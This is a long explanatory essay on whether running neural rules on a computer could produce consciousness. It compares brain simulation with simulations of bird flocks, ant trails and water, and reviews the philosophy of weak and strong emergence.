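# Can consciousness be simulated from neural rules, as flocking and water are?

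## The argument in four premises

Scientists often study a large-scale pattern by simulating the small parts that produce it. To simulate a flock of birds, a programmer writes rules for how each bird responds to its neighbours and runs them for many birds at once. A flock forms, although no line of the program describes one. Programmers simulate ant colonies in much the same way, and flowing water by writing rules for molecules.

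Some people apply the same reasoning to the mind. The brain, too, consists of many small parts, each responding to what is around it. They conclude that a computer running the rules for neurons (the brain's signalling cells), the chemicals that pass between them and the electric fields around them should become conscious, just as a computer running the rules for birds produces a flock.

Half of this argument is common in popular science. Next Big Idea Club's *The Science of Emergence* goes from ants, which find the shortest path by following scent trails, to brain cells, whose simple interactions give rise to thoughts and experiences. Moens, in *From Birds To Brains*, starts with starlings over Rome and the wetness of water, and asks whether minds come from brains in a similar way. The University of Groningen's *Greater than the Sum of its Parts*, a neuroscience textbook, also uses water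 molecules to introduce the brain. All three describe emergence, in which interactions between parts give the whole properties that the parts lack. The claim that consciousness arises from neurons as flocks arise from birds is only about brains, so it takes a further step to conclude that a program could produce consciousness.

### Consciousness, behaviour and intelligence

The argument concerns phenomenal consciousness. A system is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that system, a phrase that goes back to the philosopher Thomas Nagel. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth contrasts a bat, which probably has experiences, with a stone, which probably has none. Any experience counts, including a dull or unemotional one.

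Consciousness in this sense is distinct from behaviour. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) shows this with the case of a patient with complete locked-in syndrome, who is awake and conscious but cannot move any muscle, and so gives no outward sign of being conscious.

Consciousness is also distinct from intelligence, which Seth defines by what a system can do, such as achieving goals in many different environments. A locked-in patient can achieve almost nothing in any environment but still has experiences. An ant that learns its way home across a desert is arguably behaving intelligently, but we can accept that without deciding whether being an ant feels like anything. Seth adds that the two may well go together in practice, since some kinds of intelligence might require consciousness. Even so, evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the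 other.

Chandaria and colleagues also set aside two other senses of "consciousness". Access consciousness means that information is available across a system for reasoning, report and the control of action. Self-consciousness is a system's awareness of itself as the one having the experience. It is fairly easy to imagine a programmer building access consciousness, and perhaps a version of self-consciousness, because both can be described largely by what a system does with information. The argument concerns the further question of whether it would feel like anything to be the resulting program.

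### What a brain simulation would have to simulate

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sometimes sends one on. Incoming signals raise or lower the voltage across its outer membrane. When the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second that travels along the cell's output fibre. A synapse is a junction where one neuron acts on another. At most synapses, the arriving spike releases a neurotransmitter, a chemical that crosses a tiny gap and makes the next cell more or less likely to fire. This activity drives electric currents through the fluid between the cells, accompanied by an electric field that spreads through the tissue. Electrodes on the scalp pick up the field's large-scale changes as brain waves.

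A lower-level rule specifies how one part of a system changes in response to its surroundings. For a bird, it might be "turn toward the average heading of your neighbours". For a neuron, it might be an equation for how the membrane voltage changes as neurotransmitter arrives.

What counts as a part is much less obvious for a brain than for a flock. The Blue Brain Project's *FAQ*, from a Swiss effort to simulate brains digitally, puts the human brain at nearly 100 billion neurons and up to 1,000 trillion synapses. It also lists more than 100,000 types of protein and, in a single cell, more than a trillion organic molecules. Anyone who proposes to "simulate the neurons" has to decide how much of this detail to include. A flock simulation can apparently omit the birds' insides, but it is less clear which of a neuron's insides can be omitted if the goal is consciousness.

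### Researchers who have made the comparison

W. Daniel Hillis, who designed the Connection Machine, a computer with tens of thousands of processors working in parallel, begins *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden* (1988) with water. The same forces between molecules produce snowflakes, whirlpools and boiling, though nobody would guess this from the forces alone. Hillis says it would be very convenient if intelligence emerged from randomly connected neurons in the same sense, because an engineer could then wire up a large enough network of artificial neurons and wait for it to start thinking.

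Hillis called this idea seductive, partly as a warning. It is attractive because one could build intelligence without first understanding it. But calling intelligence emergent doesn't explain how to build it, or why the result would work if it did.

Hillis then found some encouragement in simulations of fluids. Physicists had simulated particles that all have the same mass, move at the same speed along a hexagonal grid and bounce off each other like billiard balls. Real molecules don't behave this way, yet Hillis reported that the model produced vortices and even turbulence indistinguishable from the real thing. So even a limited understanding of a system can be enough to simulate much of its behavior. But he added that the physicists knew a lot about fluids and used that knowledge to choose which features to keep. This caveat matters more for the brain, because researchers don't agree on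 which of its features are important for experience.

His own guess was more modest than the idea he started from. He thought the emergent system would be only a base on which intelligence could grow once people had taught it, somewhat as they teach a child. He estimated that such a machine would have to store about a billion bits of knowledge, give or take a factor of a hundred, and admitted to being "propelled more by hope than by the probability of success". He was writing about intelligence, so the argument about consciousness requires substituting "consciousness" for "intelligence".

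*Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* (O'Reilly, Munakata and colleagues, 2024), a textbook that teaches students to model the brain on computers, illustrates emergence with a pair of gears. Apart, the gears do nothing interesting. Once they mesh, the small one spins faster and the large one turns with more force, whether they are plastic, metal or wood. The effect depends much more on how the gears interact than on what they are made of. This raises the question of whether artificial neurons could replace biological ones if the interactions stayed the same.

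An earlier edition, which survives as LibreTexts' *Emergent Phenomena*, says that "some of us believe" consciousness can be simulated from neural rules, and that a big enough computer simulation with its neurons in the right configuration will support it. The bolder version on the book's website, also titled *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience*, says it is unclear why such a simulated brain would not be conscious. It cites the intelligent behaviour of large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, as a reason to think that artificial neurons will suffice. Both versions add that interaction with a body and an environment is probably critical, so the simulated brain would need to live in a robot or a virtual world.

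This is a clear statement of the view by people who build brain models for a living, but the argument has gaps. Saying "unclear why not" shifts the burden of proof to the other side without giving a reason, and the success of language models is evidence about intelligence rather than consciousness. The gear example supports replacing neurons with other working devices, since a wooden gear and a metal gear both turn. But a gear in a computer simulation is not a gear made of another material, so the argument needs a further step to show that a program could replace neurons too.

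### The premises and the conclusion

Laid out in full, the argument has four premises.

1. Running lower-level rules reproduces flocks, ant colonies and fluids.
2. Consciousness emerges from the brain in the same way.
3. Researchers can find the brain's lower-level rules, and a computer can run them.
4. A simulation that reproduces the brain's workings has what the brain has.

The conclusion is that a computer running the brain's rules would be conscious.

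To be plausible, Premise 4 has to mean that the simulation has every property the brain has *because of* its workings. Nobody expects a simulated brain to weigh 1.4 kilograms or to need a blood supply. Under Premise 2, consciousness is one of the properties that result from the brain's workings.

To see why the conclusion needs all four, take them away one at a time.

Without premise 1, the argument has no track record to draw on, and "in the same way" in premise 2 no longer refers to anything. The conclusion might still be true. A functionalist, who holds that the right pattern of causes and effects among a system's parts is enough for a mental state, could believe it. But then the support for the conclusion would come from functionalism, not from the comparison with flocks and water.

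Premise 2 would be false if consciousness depended on the brain through an extra law of nature that does not follow, even in principle, from any facts about neurons. Philosophers call this strong emergence. In weak emergence, the large-scale property does follow from the rules, but someone has to run them to find out. If consciousness is strongly emergent, a computer could run every neural rule perfectly and still not produce consciousness, because the extra law might apply to living tissue but not to chips.

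Premise 3 could fail because researchers never learn the rules, or because they learn them but a digital computer cannot run them exactly. The Blue Brain Project itself says that mapping every detail of the brain by experiment is not feasible. Seth suggests that continuous electromagnetic fields, fine-grained timing and freely diffusing neurotransmitters could all involve functions that a digital computer cannot run exactly, although computers routinely approximate continuous processes. Whether an approximation is good enough matters because fields and neurotransmitters are two of the three items that the everyday version of the argument proposes to simulate.

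*Consciousness* (2014), a paper defending integrated information theory, grants nearly everything else in the argument but rejects premise 4. On that theory, consciousness is a physical system's own integrated structure of causes and effects. The paper argues that even if software faithfully simulated all the relevant interactions in the relevant part of a human brain, down to the biophysics of its synapses, the simulation would not be conscious. It compares this to simulating a giant star, which does not bend space-time around the computer.

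Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, reply that the answer depends on what consciousness is grounded in. If it is grounded in a particular chemistry or an electromagnetic field, digital simulation may well fail to produce it. If it is grounded in the causal organisation that carries information through the brain, then calling a system a simulation does not show that it lacks anything. They claim only that "it's a simulation, so it isn't conscious" is not a valid inference, not that every brain simulation would be conscious. Both papers' positions are compatible with an excellent brain simulation, so a better one would not by itself end the dispute.

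### Predicting consciousness and producing it

A simulation is a computer process whose states represent the states of another system and change as they do. Kanai and Ma describe the states of a neural simulation as numbers in memory that people interpret as membrane voltages, synaptic strengths or neurotransmitter concentrations. To instantiate a property is to actually have it, rather than to represent it. A boiling kettle instantiates a temperature of 100 degrees, while a program that stores the number 100 under the label "temperature" only represents it, and can do so on a cold chip.

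"Simulating consciousness" can therefore mean two quite different things.

Simulating consciousness can mean predicting when and how a brain is conscious, as a weather model predicts rain. For example, a program could take measurements of a patient's brain and a dose of anaesthetic, run the neural rules forward, and predict that the patient will lose consciousness in forty seconds. The program would need good rules, so some of premise 3 has to hold. It would also need a way to read consciousness off the simulated brain states. This is a small part of what Chandaria and colleagues call the mapping problem: finding out which features of a system's organisation go with which experiences. Reliable correlations from earlier patients might be enough for that, whatever the deeper explanation for them. Such predictions don't depend on premise 4, just as a rain forecast can be right to the minute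 while the computer stays dry.

The other meaning is producing consciousness in the computer, so that there is something it is like to be the running simulation. The argument's conclusion uses this meaning and therefore needs premise 4. Accurate predictions can't replace that premise, because the anaesthesia program would print the same forty seconds whether or not anything in the machine had an experience. Convincing conversation can't replace it either. Chandaria and colleagues point out that a system optimised to talk like a person will do so whether or not it has the states that such talk normally signals.

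The difference is easy to miss with flocks, since people who simulate a flock usually want the pattern, and the pattern is there on the screen. A research proposal to simulate a brain can also obscure it. Scientific American's *$1.3B 'Brain in a Box' Project Faces Skepticism* describes Henry Markram's plan for the Human Brain Project as a supercomputer simulation of everything known about the brain, from the ion channels in cell membranes to the mechanisms behind conscious decision-making. Even if a machine fully met that description by modelling those mechanisms and predicting what they do, it would still be an open question whether the machine itself was conscious.

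## How flocks, ant colonies and fluids are simulated

Premise 1 has the most evidence of the four premises, and hardly anyone disputes that running lower-level rules can reproduce flocks, ant colonies and fluids. We still need to know how these simulations work to judge premise 2, which is that consciousness emerges "in the same way".

### Flocks

The best-known flock simulation came from computer animation. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, wanted a flock on film without scripting the path of every bird. He programmed a single simulated bird, which he named a boid, made many copies and let them interact. Each boid follows three rules, in this order of priority:

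1. Don't collide with nearby flockmates.
2. Match the speed and heading of nearby flockmates.
3. Stay close to nearby flockmates.

At each step, the program works out the acceleration that each rule alone would give the boid. Reynolds first averaged these accelerations, which worked well enough in open air. Near an obstacle, averaging could fail because strong pushes to the left and right would cancel out and the boid would fly into the wall. So he limited each boid's total acceleration per step and divided it among the rules in order of priority. If avoiding a collision uses up the whole amount, the other rules have no effect in that step. The program then moves every boid forward a little and repeats the process.

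Boids released near one another draw together, line up and turn in unison. A large flock splits to pass an obstacle. Under all three rules, each boid responds only to nearby flockmates, a restriction Reynolds found essential. In an earlier version, each boid steered toward the centre of the entire flock, and a widely scattered flock would converge on that point all at once. In another version, attraction and repulsion varied with distance as in a spring, and the flock bounced. Motion was calmer and more natural when a neighbour's influence fell off with the square of its distance, which also agreed with measurements of schooling fish.

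Reynolds judged largely by eye whether a simulated flock looked "more natural", and admitted that the success of his simulations was "difficult to measure objectively". They showed some agreement with published statistics on real flocks and schools, and many viewers immediately recognised a flock. He also thought his model suited fish and herds better than birds, since birds can see much further than a boid's neighbourhood extends.

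Physicists supplied a measure. In 1995, Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues, in *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles*, described a model even simpler than Reynolds's. Its "birds" are points that move at constant speed across a flat square, and a point that leaves at one edge comes back in at the opposite edge. There is only one rule. At every step, each bird takes the average heading of all the birds within a fixed distance, itself included, plus a random error:

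new heading = average heading of the neighbourhood + random error

The model averages headings by treating each one as an arrow and adding the arrows, because averaging the angles as ordinary numbers can give the wrong direction. Two birds heading at 350 and 10 degrees are flying almost the same way, but the average of the two numbers is 180 degrees, which is backwards. If three birds close together are heading at 0, 0 and 90 degrees, their arrows are (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), which add up to (2, 1), an arrow pointing at about 27 degrees. Without the random error, all three birds would fly in that direction at the next step.

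The same sum shows how orderly the flock is:

alignment = length of the summed headings ÷ number of birds

For the three birds, the summed arrow has length √(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.24, and dividing by three gives an alignment of about 0.75. One step later, all three have the same heading and the alignment is 1. Two birds flying in opposite directions have an alignment of 0, and a large crowd flying in random directions has an alignment close to 0.

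Alignment is a macro-variable, a quantity computed from many parts. No single bird in the example has an alignment of 0.75. But once you know every bird's heading, you can calculate the alignment, and there is nothing more to discover about it.

Vicsek and colleagues used this measure while varying the crowding and the size of the random error. When 300 birds were spread thinly and the errors were small, the birds formed small groups that moved in different directions. When the birds were more crowded and the errors were large, they moved at random, apart from some correlation between them. When the birds were crowded and the errors were small, they all moved in the same direction, which the program did not specify. Vicsek and colleagues compared this to magnetism, in which the atoms of a piece of iron line up once it is cool enough. The random error corresponds to temperature, and the flock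 begins to move in one direction when the error falls below a critical size.

That critical value is not in the rule. The physicists had to run the model to find it, which makes it a good example of weak emergence. People disagreed over whether alignment rises smoothly below the critical value, as the 1995 paper claimed, or jumps. *Phase transitions in swarming systems* (2009) reviews the dispute and reports a smooth rise in simulations of up to 131,044 birds, at least when each bird moves only a short way per step.

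Neither model's rules came from measurements of birds in flight. For *Interaction Ruling Animal Collective Behaviour Depends on Topological rather than Metric Distance* (2007), Ballerini, Cabibbo and colleagues photographed starlings over Rome's Termini railway station. They used pairs of photographs to reconstruct the three-dimensional positions of birds in ten flocks, the largest with about 2,600 members.

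Photographs don't show which neighbours a starling is responding to, so Ballerini and colleagues had to infer it. They found that a starling's nearest neighbour is rarely straight ahead of it or straight behind. This pattern weakens with each successive neighbour and disappears beyond the sixth or seventh. Neighbours farther away are spread evenly in all directions, as they would be if the birds had no influence on one another. The researchers concluded that a starling interacts with its nearest six or seven neighbours.

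Starlings apparently keep track of a fixed number of neighbours, about six or seven, however far away they are. Ballerini and colleagues compared flocks of different densities, in which the average distance to the nearest neighbour ranged from 0.68 metres in the densest flock to 1.51 metres in the sparsest. If starlings instead responded to every bird within a fixed distance, each would respond to about ten birds in the densest flock and only one in the sparsest. The number of birds in the interaction range did not vary with density in this way.

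The fixed-distance rule, which Reynolds and Vicsek both used, is wrong for starlings but still produces flocks. Ballerini and colleagues simulated both rules and found that either could hold a flock together if nothing disturbed it. When they added a simulated predator, flocks under the fixed-distance rule most often broke into five pieces, while flocks under the fixed-number rule most often stayed whole. Kumar and De (2021), in *Flocking*, also got orderly flocks from both rules, as long as the distance or the number of neighbours was above a threshold. They found the fixed-number rule more effective.

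### Ant colonies

Many ants communicate by pheromone, a chemical they leave on the ground that attracts other ants. In a double-bridge experiment, researchers connect a nest to a food source with a bridge that splits into two branches and rejoins, then count how many ants take each branch.

*Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant* (Goss, Aron and Deneubourg, 1989) reported the classic version of an experiment in which ants choose between two branches. The counts here come from *A new approach in understanding pheromone based collective behavior of ants* (von Thienen, 2016). When the branches were equally long, more than 80 percent of the ants took the same branch in 23 of 26 runs. They favoured one branch in 10 of those runs and the other in 13, about what you'd expect if chance decided between them. When one branch was twice as long as the other, more than 80 percent of the ants took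 the short one in 13 of 14 runs.

Jean-Louis Deneubourg's group in Brussels explained these results with a formula for how an ant chooses at the fork. If A and B are the amounts of pheromone on the two branches, the probability that the next ant takes branch A is:

P(A) = (k + A)^n / [(k + A)^n + (k + B)^n]

The number k sets how much pheromone it takes before ants respond noticeably, and n sets how strongly they favour the branch with more of it. The simulations of the 1989 experiments used k = 20 and n = 2.

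Suppose that each ant leaves one unit of pheromone and that none evaporates. The first ant chooses at random. If it takes branch A, the probability that the second ant does the same is only about 0.52, so chance still dominates. Now suppose that ten ants have taken A and none has taken B:

P(A) = (20 + 10)² / [(20 + 10)² + (20 + 0)²] = 900 / 1,300 ≈ 0.69

Later there might be 100 units of pheromone on A and 30 on B, and the probability that the next ant takes A is 0.85. If 85 of the next hundred ants take A, the amounts become 185 and 45, and the probability rises to 0.91. Each ant responds only to the pheromone in front of it, but it also adds to what the next ant will find, so a small lead that may have begun by chance grows into a trail.

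The exponent makes the lead grow. With n = 1, amounts of 100 and 30 would give a probability of 0.71, and further traffic would on average leave it there, so the ants would keep using both branches in roughly the same proportions.

When one branch is shorter, chance affects the outcome less. The ants that took the short branch reach the food first. When they start back, the food end of the long branch has no pheromone yet, so they tend to return the way they came and mark the short branch again. The colony ends up using the shorter path even though no ant has compared the two.

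But the mechanism can also trap a colony on the longer route. In a review of self-organisation in social insects, Bonabeau, Theraulaz and colleagues note that if the experimenter adds the short branch after a trail has formed on the long one, the ants don't switch, because the long branch already has too much pheromone. They also report that colonies of another species, *Lasius niger*, can find the short branch even when it is added late, because an ant walking nearly at right angles to its goal often turns back. A simulation of this behaviour needs a rule for the individual ant's memory of direction as well as a rule for pheromone.

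The formula explains why the ants settle on one branch, but von Thienen found that the simulated runs did not closely match the real ones, even though the modellers could choose k and n to get the best fit. When he measured how ants respond to different amounts of pheromone and put realistic values into the formula, the model no longer explained the experiments. The model explained them, and matched their numbers, only after he replaced the formula with one from psychophysics, the study of how sensation depends on the strength of a stimulus.

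### Flowing water

There are at least three ways to simulate water, and they start from very different descriptions of it.

To simulate water, engineers and film studios mostly start from the Navier-Stokes equations, which date from the nineteenth century. These treat water as a continuous substance with a velocity and a pressure at every point, and apply Newton's second law to each small parcel of it. A parcel speeds up, slows down or turns because of differences in pressure across it, friction with neighbouring parcels moving at different speeds, and outside forces such as gravity. Because water barely compresses, the equations also set the flow out of any region equal to the flow into it. The strength of the friction is given by a single number, the viscosity, which people usually measure.

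These equations describe pressure and flow velocity, which are macro-variables averaged over enormous numbers of molecules, rather than the molecules themselves. Most of the simulated water that people have seen is therefore not an example of premise 1, because it starts from rules for large-scale quantities. Simulating water from its parts requires the other two methods.

Molecular dynamics simulates a fluid's individual molecules. A typical model represents each water molecule as three points, one for the oxygen atom and two for the hydrogens, each with a fixed electric charge. The program adds up the forces on each molecule from the others, uses Newton's laws to calculate where every molecule will be about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second) later, and then repeats the calculation from the new positions. In 1971 Aneesur Rahman and Frank Stillinger used molecular dynamics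 to simulate liquid water with 216 molecules, whereas a drop from a tap contains more than a billion trillion.

A molecular simulation of water has no rule that makes the water liquid. The temperature comes from the molecules' average energy of motion, and the density comes from how closely they pack at a given pressure. Researchers compare properties like these with those of real water, with mixed results. TIP3P, a three-point model widely used in biochemistry, has nearly the right density at room temperature, but its viscosity is only about a third of real water's, and its ice melts at a temperature more than 100 degrees too low.

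Molecular dynamics is also far too slow to simulate even a glass of water, because a single microsecond takes about a billion steps. Lattice gases, the third method, are faster because they reduce the molecules to identical particles that move at one speed along the lines of a grid. At each time step, every particle moves to the next grid point, and particles that meet there may collide and leave in new directions. The programmer then averages the particles' motion over patches of many grid points to get the flow.

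Hardy, Pomeau and de Pazzis published the first lattice gas, HPP, in 1973. Its particles move in four directions on a square grid. When two particles meet head-on, both leave at right angles to the way they came. Otherwise, particles pass straight through each other. Collisions conserve the number of particles and their total momentum, as collisions between real molecules do.

The flow comes out wrong, though, with square eddies, partly because each row of the grid keeps its own sideways momentum forever. A particle moving sideways stays in its row unless it collides head-on with another. The two then leave the row, but their sideways momenta were equal and opposite, so the row's total doesn't change. Particles passing through vertically have no sideways momentum to add. A fast row can therefore slide past a slow one without either affecting the other, whereas in real water friction would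 even out their speeds.

The problem with a square grid is that it has preferred directions, unlike water. The momentum a particle carries across a surface depends on its direction twice, because direction affects both how much of its momentum points across the surface and how quickly it crosses. The flow also changes how many particles move in each grid direction, and the size of that change depends on the direction twice more. The transport of momentum therefore depends on a sum over all the grid directions, where each term is the fourth power of the cosine of the angle between the flow and that grid direction.

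On the square grid, a flow along one of the lines makes angles of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees with the grid's four directions. The fourth powers of the cosines of these angles add up to 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2. If the flow is turned by 45 degrees, each term becomes 1/4 and the sum is 1, so the same flow behaves differently depending on its direction.

Frisch, Hasslacher and Pomeau fixed this in 1986 with FHP, the hexagonal gas that encouraged Hillis. Its particles move on a hexagonal grid, each in one of six possible directions. The sum is 1 + 1 + 4 × 1/16 = 2.25 along a grid line, 4 × 9/16 = 2.25 halfway between two grid lines, and 2.25 at every other angle. Two particles that meet head-on leave along one of the other two lines, chosen at random. Three particles that meet symmetrically bounce back the way they came. Without this three-way collision, the gas would conserve an extra quantity that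 real fluids don't. With these rules, the averaged motion follows the Navier-Stokes equations at low speeds.

Even then, the simulated flow carries eddies along too slowly, so users have to rescale time. The method also doesn't extend directly to three dimensions, because no regular three-dimensional grid with a single particle speed has enough symmetry. Physicists solved this by projecting a suitable four-dimensional grid down to three dimensions, although water molecules don't move that way.

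### Success depends on a macro-variable

People say that a simulation reproduces a flock when it gets certain macro-variables right, such as alignment or the number of pieces left after an attack. For ants, the usual macro-variable is the share of traffic on each branch, and for water it might be density or viscosity. All of these are defined in terms of what the parts do, which makes premise 1 easy to test. Researchers can calculate the quantity from the simulated parts, measure it in the real system and compare the two.

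A simulation can reproduce some properties of a system and miss others. The TIP3P model of water gets the density right but not the viscosity, and a flock model in which each bird responds to neighbours within a fixed distance reproduces alignment but does badly when the flock is attacked. To say that running the rules reproduces a flock is to say that it matches particular quantities, to some accuracy, under particular conditions. Whether a program that does all of this contains a flock or only represents one is a separate question.

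A flock's alignment is the length of the birds' summed headings divided by the number of birds. The obvious way to extend premise 1 to consciousness would require a similar quantity, one that anyone could calculate from the states of all the neurons and that is consciousness itself. No such formula is agreed on. Consciousness may still emerge from neurons, but extending the premise from flocks to brains needs a separate argument.

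### The rules need not be the true ones

The fixed-distance flocks suggest that a simulation can produce the right pattern from the wrong rules. Ants provide a clearer case, because researchers have measured the real rule. For *Individual rules for trail pattern formation in Argentine ants (Linepithema humile)*, Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues (2012) filmed ants exploring an empty arena, analysed about 600,000 short stretches of their paths, and estimated the pheromone at each spot from how many ants had already walked over it. They found that an ant's turning angle is proportional to the difference between the pheromone on its left and on its right, divided by the total.

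This is a problem for the choice formula. A proportional response corresponds to n = 1, and with n = 1 the ants should never settle on one branch. But when Perna and colleagues simulated ants with the measured rule, about 70 percent ended up on the same branch. This happens because an ant that senses slightly more pheromone on the right drifts slightly to the right, with random errors along the way. The probability that it reaches the fork on the right-hand side then rises steeply with the size of the drift, much as it would under Deneubourg's formula. So the randomness of the ant's walk can produce the disproportionate choice that Deneubourg had attributed to its response.

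In *Emergent stigmergy and pheromone-guided decisions in a foraging collective*, Manoj and Prasath (2026) get similar results without building pheromone into their model. Their ants move to minimise a cost, with rewards for reaching food and for being where other ants are returning from it. Solving the equations produces a quantity that builds up where returning ants walk and fades with time, as pheromone does. The simulated colony prefers a shorter branch but can get stuck on a longer one. It also settles on one of two equal branches, provided that outgoing ants mark the trail nearly as heavily as returning ones. The busier branch then carries up to 80 percent of the traffic. Manoj and Prasath acknowledge that no ant could solve these equations exactly, since that would require knowing future costs.

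Physicists can explain why such different rules produce the same fluid flow. If collisions conserve particles and momentum and nothing else, and if no direction is special, then slow, large-scale flow must obey equations of the Navier-Stokes form. The details of the molecules affect only a few numbers, such as the viscosity. That is why a gas of identical particles on a hexagonal grid can be used to simulate water.

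This suggests that a brain simulation may not need to include every protein. But nobody has a comparable argument for brains, and a simulation may match the large-scale measurements with the wrong rules. That hardly matters for a flock in a film, but premise 4 applies to a simulation that reproduces the brain's *workings*, so a program that produced realistic brain waves from made-up neurons would not obviously qualify.

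### Finding out which details matter

In these cases, researchers mostly found out which details matter by building a simulation, comparing it with the real thing and looking for the reason when the two disagreed. It was hard to guess beforehand. The shape of the grid ruined HPP, while Vicsek and colleagues could change the speed of the birds by a factor of a hundred without affecting their results.

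Crowded bridges are another example. The choice formula treats ants as having no bodies, so any number of them can share a branch. This doesn't matter on a wide bridge. But in the experiments in *Optimal traffic organisation in ants under crowded conditions*, ants on a narrow, busy bridge went back to using both branches about equally, though pheromone alone should lead most of them onto one. *Analytical and Numerical Investigation of Ant Behavior Under Crowded Conditions* (2008) traces this to collisions. An ant entering a branch runs into ants coming the other way, gets pushed back to the fork, and takes the other branch about 60 percent of the time. When the modellers added this pushing, the simulated ants also used both branches about equally.

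The rule Perna and colleagues measured for how ants respond to pheromone produced trails in a simulated open arena, but the trails formed too early, wound about too much and had too many loops. They concluded that the response to pheromone is not enough to explain the trails, and suggested that ants may also keep track of their position and direction. They could tell that something was missing only because they had real trails to compare with the simulated ones.

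Someone simulating a brain can use the same method for many purposes. They could leave out the electric fields between neurons and check whether the simulated cells still fire when real ones do. If they don't, the fields matter for spiking. If they do, that is good evidence that a model of spiking can omit the fields, but it would not show whether a model of experience can.

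## Whether consciousness emerges in the same sense

According to premise 2, consciousness emerges from neurons in the same way as a flock emerges from birds. A flock is weakly emergent, meaning that it follows from the rules for individual birds. The premise therefore holds only if consciousness also follows from the rules for neurons, and many philosophers think it doesn't.

### Flocks and fluids are weakly emergent

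*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) gives the usual definition of weak emergence. It applies to a system of parts whose states change according to a rule, and to a large-scale state made up entirely of the parts' states. The large-scale state is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rule and the external conditions, but only by simulation. The external conditions are the starting arrangement and any accidents along the way, such as random errors.

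Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised on a grid of square cells, each either alive or dead. At every step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive. A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, and any other live cell dies. Some starting patterns are easy to predict. In a block of four live cells, each cell has three live neighbours, so the block never changes. But a five-cell pattern called the R pentomino spreads wildly, and nobody knows how to tell from its shape whether it will grow forever. People had to run it to find out that it stops growing after 1,103 steps.

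According to Bedau, even a being who could calculate far faster than we can would still have to go through the steps, so the need for them doesn't come from human limitations. He admits that he knows of no proof that the R pentomino has no shortcut. There is a proof for Life as a whole. Conway showed that its patterns can form a computer capable of running any program, so no procedure can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually settle down.

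The flock model of Vicsek and colleagues fits Bedau's definition well. The parts are the birds, the rule is that each bird takes the average heading of its neighbourhood, and the external conditions are the starting positions, the starting headings and the random errors. Together these determine whether the flock's alignment exceeds 0.9 after a thousand steps, but as far as anyone knows, you have to run the model to find out.

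In fluids, the exact pattern of eddies behind an obstacle a minute from now is also generally weakly emergent by Bedau's strict test. The general law of flow doesn't meet that test, because physicists showed mathematically, without needing to run the model, that a hexagonal lattice gas obeys the Navier-Stokes equations at low speeds.

Berenstain argues in *Strengthening Weak Emergence* that the test also counts too many things as emergent. The exact positions of a thousand randomly moving birds might be derivable only by simulation, but hardly anyone would call them emergent. She adds the condition that the large-scale state must be compressible, meaning that a short description can replace a long one. A flock meets this condition because, when all the birds are flying north, a single heading describes the direction of every bird.

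For premise 2, the important part of Bedau's definition is the requirement that the large-scale state consist entirely of the states of the parts. Alignment clearly meets this requirement. People disagree about whether consciousness consists of the states of neurons in this way, so the definition can't settle the matter. Bedau didn't claim that consciousness is weakly emergent. He wrote that even good evidence that it is, which he thought might be impossible to get, would leave some of the philosophical puzzles about consciousness unsolved.

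### Strong emergence

The classic account of strong emergence is Broad's *Mechanism and Its Alternatives* (1925), although Broad called it just "emergence". He compared a clock with silver chloride. Someone who has never seen a clock can predict how it will behave from its construction and the general laws of mechanics, which they can learn by studying other things. But in Broad's day, a chemist who knew all about silver, chlorine and their other compounds still had to examine silver chloride itself to learn its properties.

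Broad thought it might be impossible to deduce the properties of silver chloride from those of silver and chlorine, and not merely because we know too little. A separate law of nature, not implied by any more general law, might connect silver and chlorine, combined in just this way, with the properties of the compound. The parts would still completely determine the whole, since every sample of silver chloride would have the same properties.

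Chemistry was a poor example, because within a few years physicists began to explain chemical bonds using quantum mechanics. Quantum mechanics doesn't affect Broad's other example, the smell of ammonia. He imagined an archangel who could see atoms and had unlimited mathematical ability. If a compound's behavior follows from its parts, as a clock's does, the archangel could deduce that nitrogen and hydrogen form ammonia, that ammonia is a gas, and that it dissolves easily in water. He could also deduce what it does to the lining of a human nose and the nerves behind it. But Broad argued that he could not know what ammonia smells like, or that it smells at all, unless he had smelled it or someone had told him.

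David Chalmers, the best-known modern defender of this position, thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence. In *Varieties of Emergence* (2002), he defines a phenomenon as strongly emergent when nobody could deduce the truths about it from truths about the lower level, even in principle (the published version, *Strong and weak emergence* (2006), keeps this definition). He thinks an ideal reasoner could not deduce the facts about consciousness from the physical facts alone, but could deduce everything else, including chemistry, biology and economics, from the two together.

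### The structure-and-dynamics argument

Chalmers has an argument for treating consciousness as a special case. Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, presents it as an argument about what physical explanations can explain. Applied to a brain simulation, it runs as follows:

1. Lower-level rules yield only facts about structure and dynamics, meaning how things are arranged and how they change and affect one another.
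2. Facts about experience are not facts of this kind, and do not follow from them.
3. So facts about experience do not follow from the lower-level rules.

A simulation makes the first step fairly easy to accept. The rule for a neuron calculates new voltages and chemical concentrations from the current ones. If you run it for every neuron in a brain for a year, you get an enormous record of these values. You could use the record to calculate how many neurons fire in sync or to predict what the simulated person will say next, but these are also facts about arrangement and change.

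The second step is the controversial one, and Chalmers supports it with two thought experiments. In the first, from the philosopher Frank Jackson, Mary is a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. It seems that she won't know what it is like to see red until she leaves the room and sees a tomato. Giving her a perfect brain simulation wouldn't obviously help. She could run it for a person looking at a tomato, inspect any cell and correctly predict that the person will say "red", and still not know what red looks like.

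The other thought experiment involves a philosophical zombie, an exact physical copy of a person that has no experience. Chalmers thinks the laws of nature probably rule zombies out. He claims only that the idea contains no contradiction, and it would contain one if the physical facts alone implied experience. The equivalent idea for a flock does contain a contradiction. You can't imagine a thousand birds all heading north with an alignment of 0, because their headings fix the alignment.

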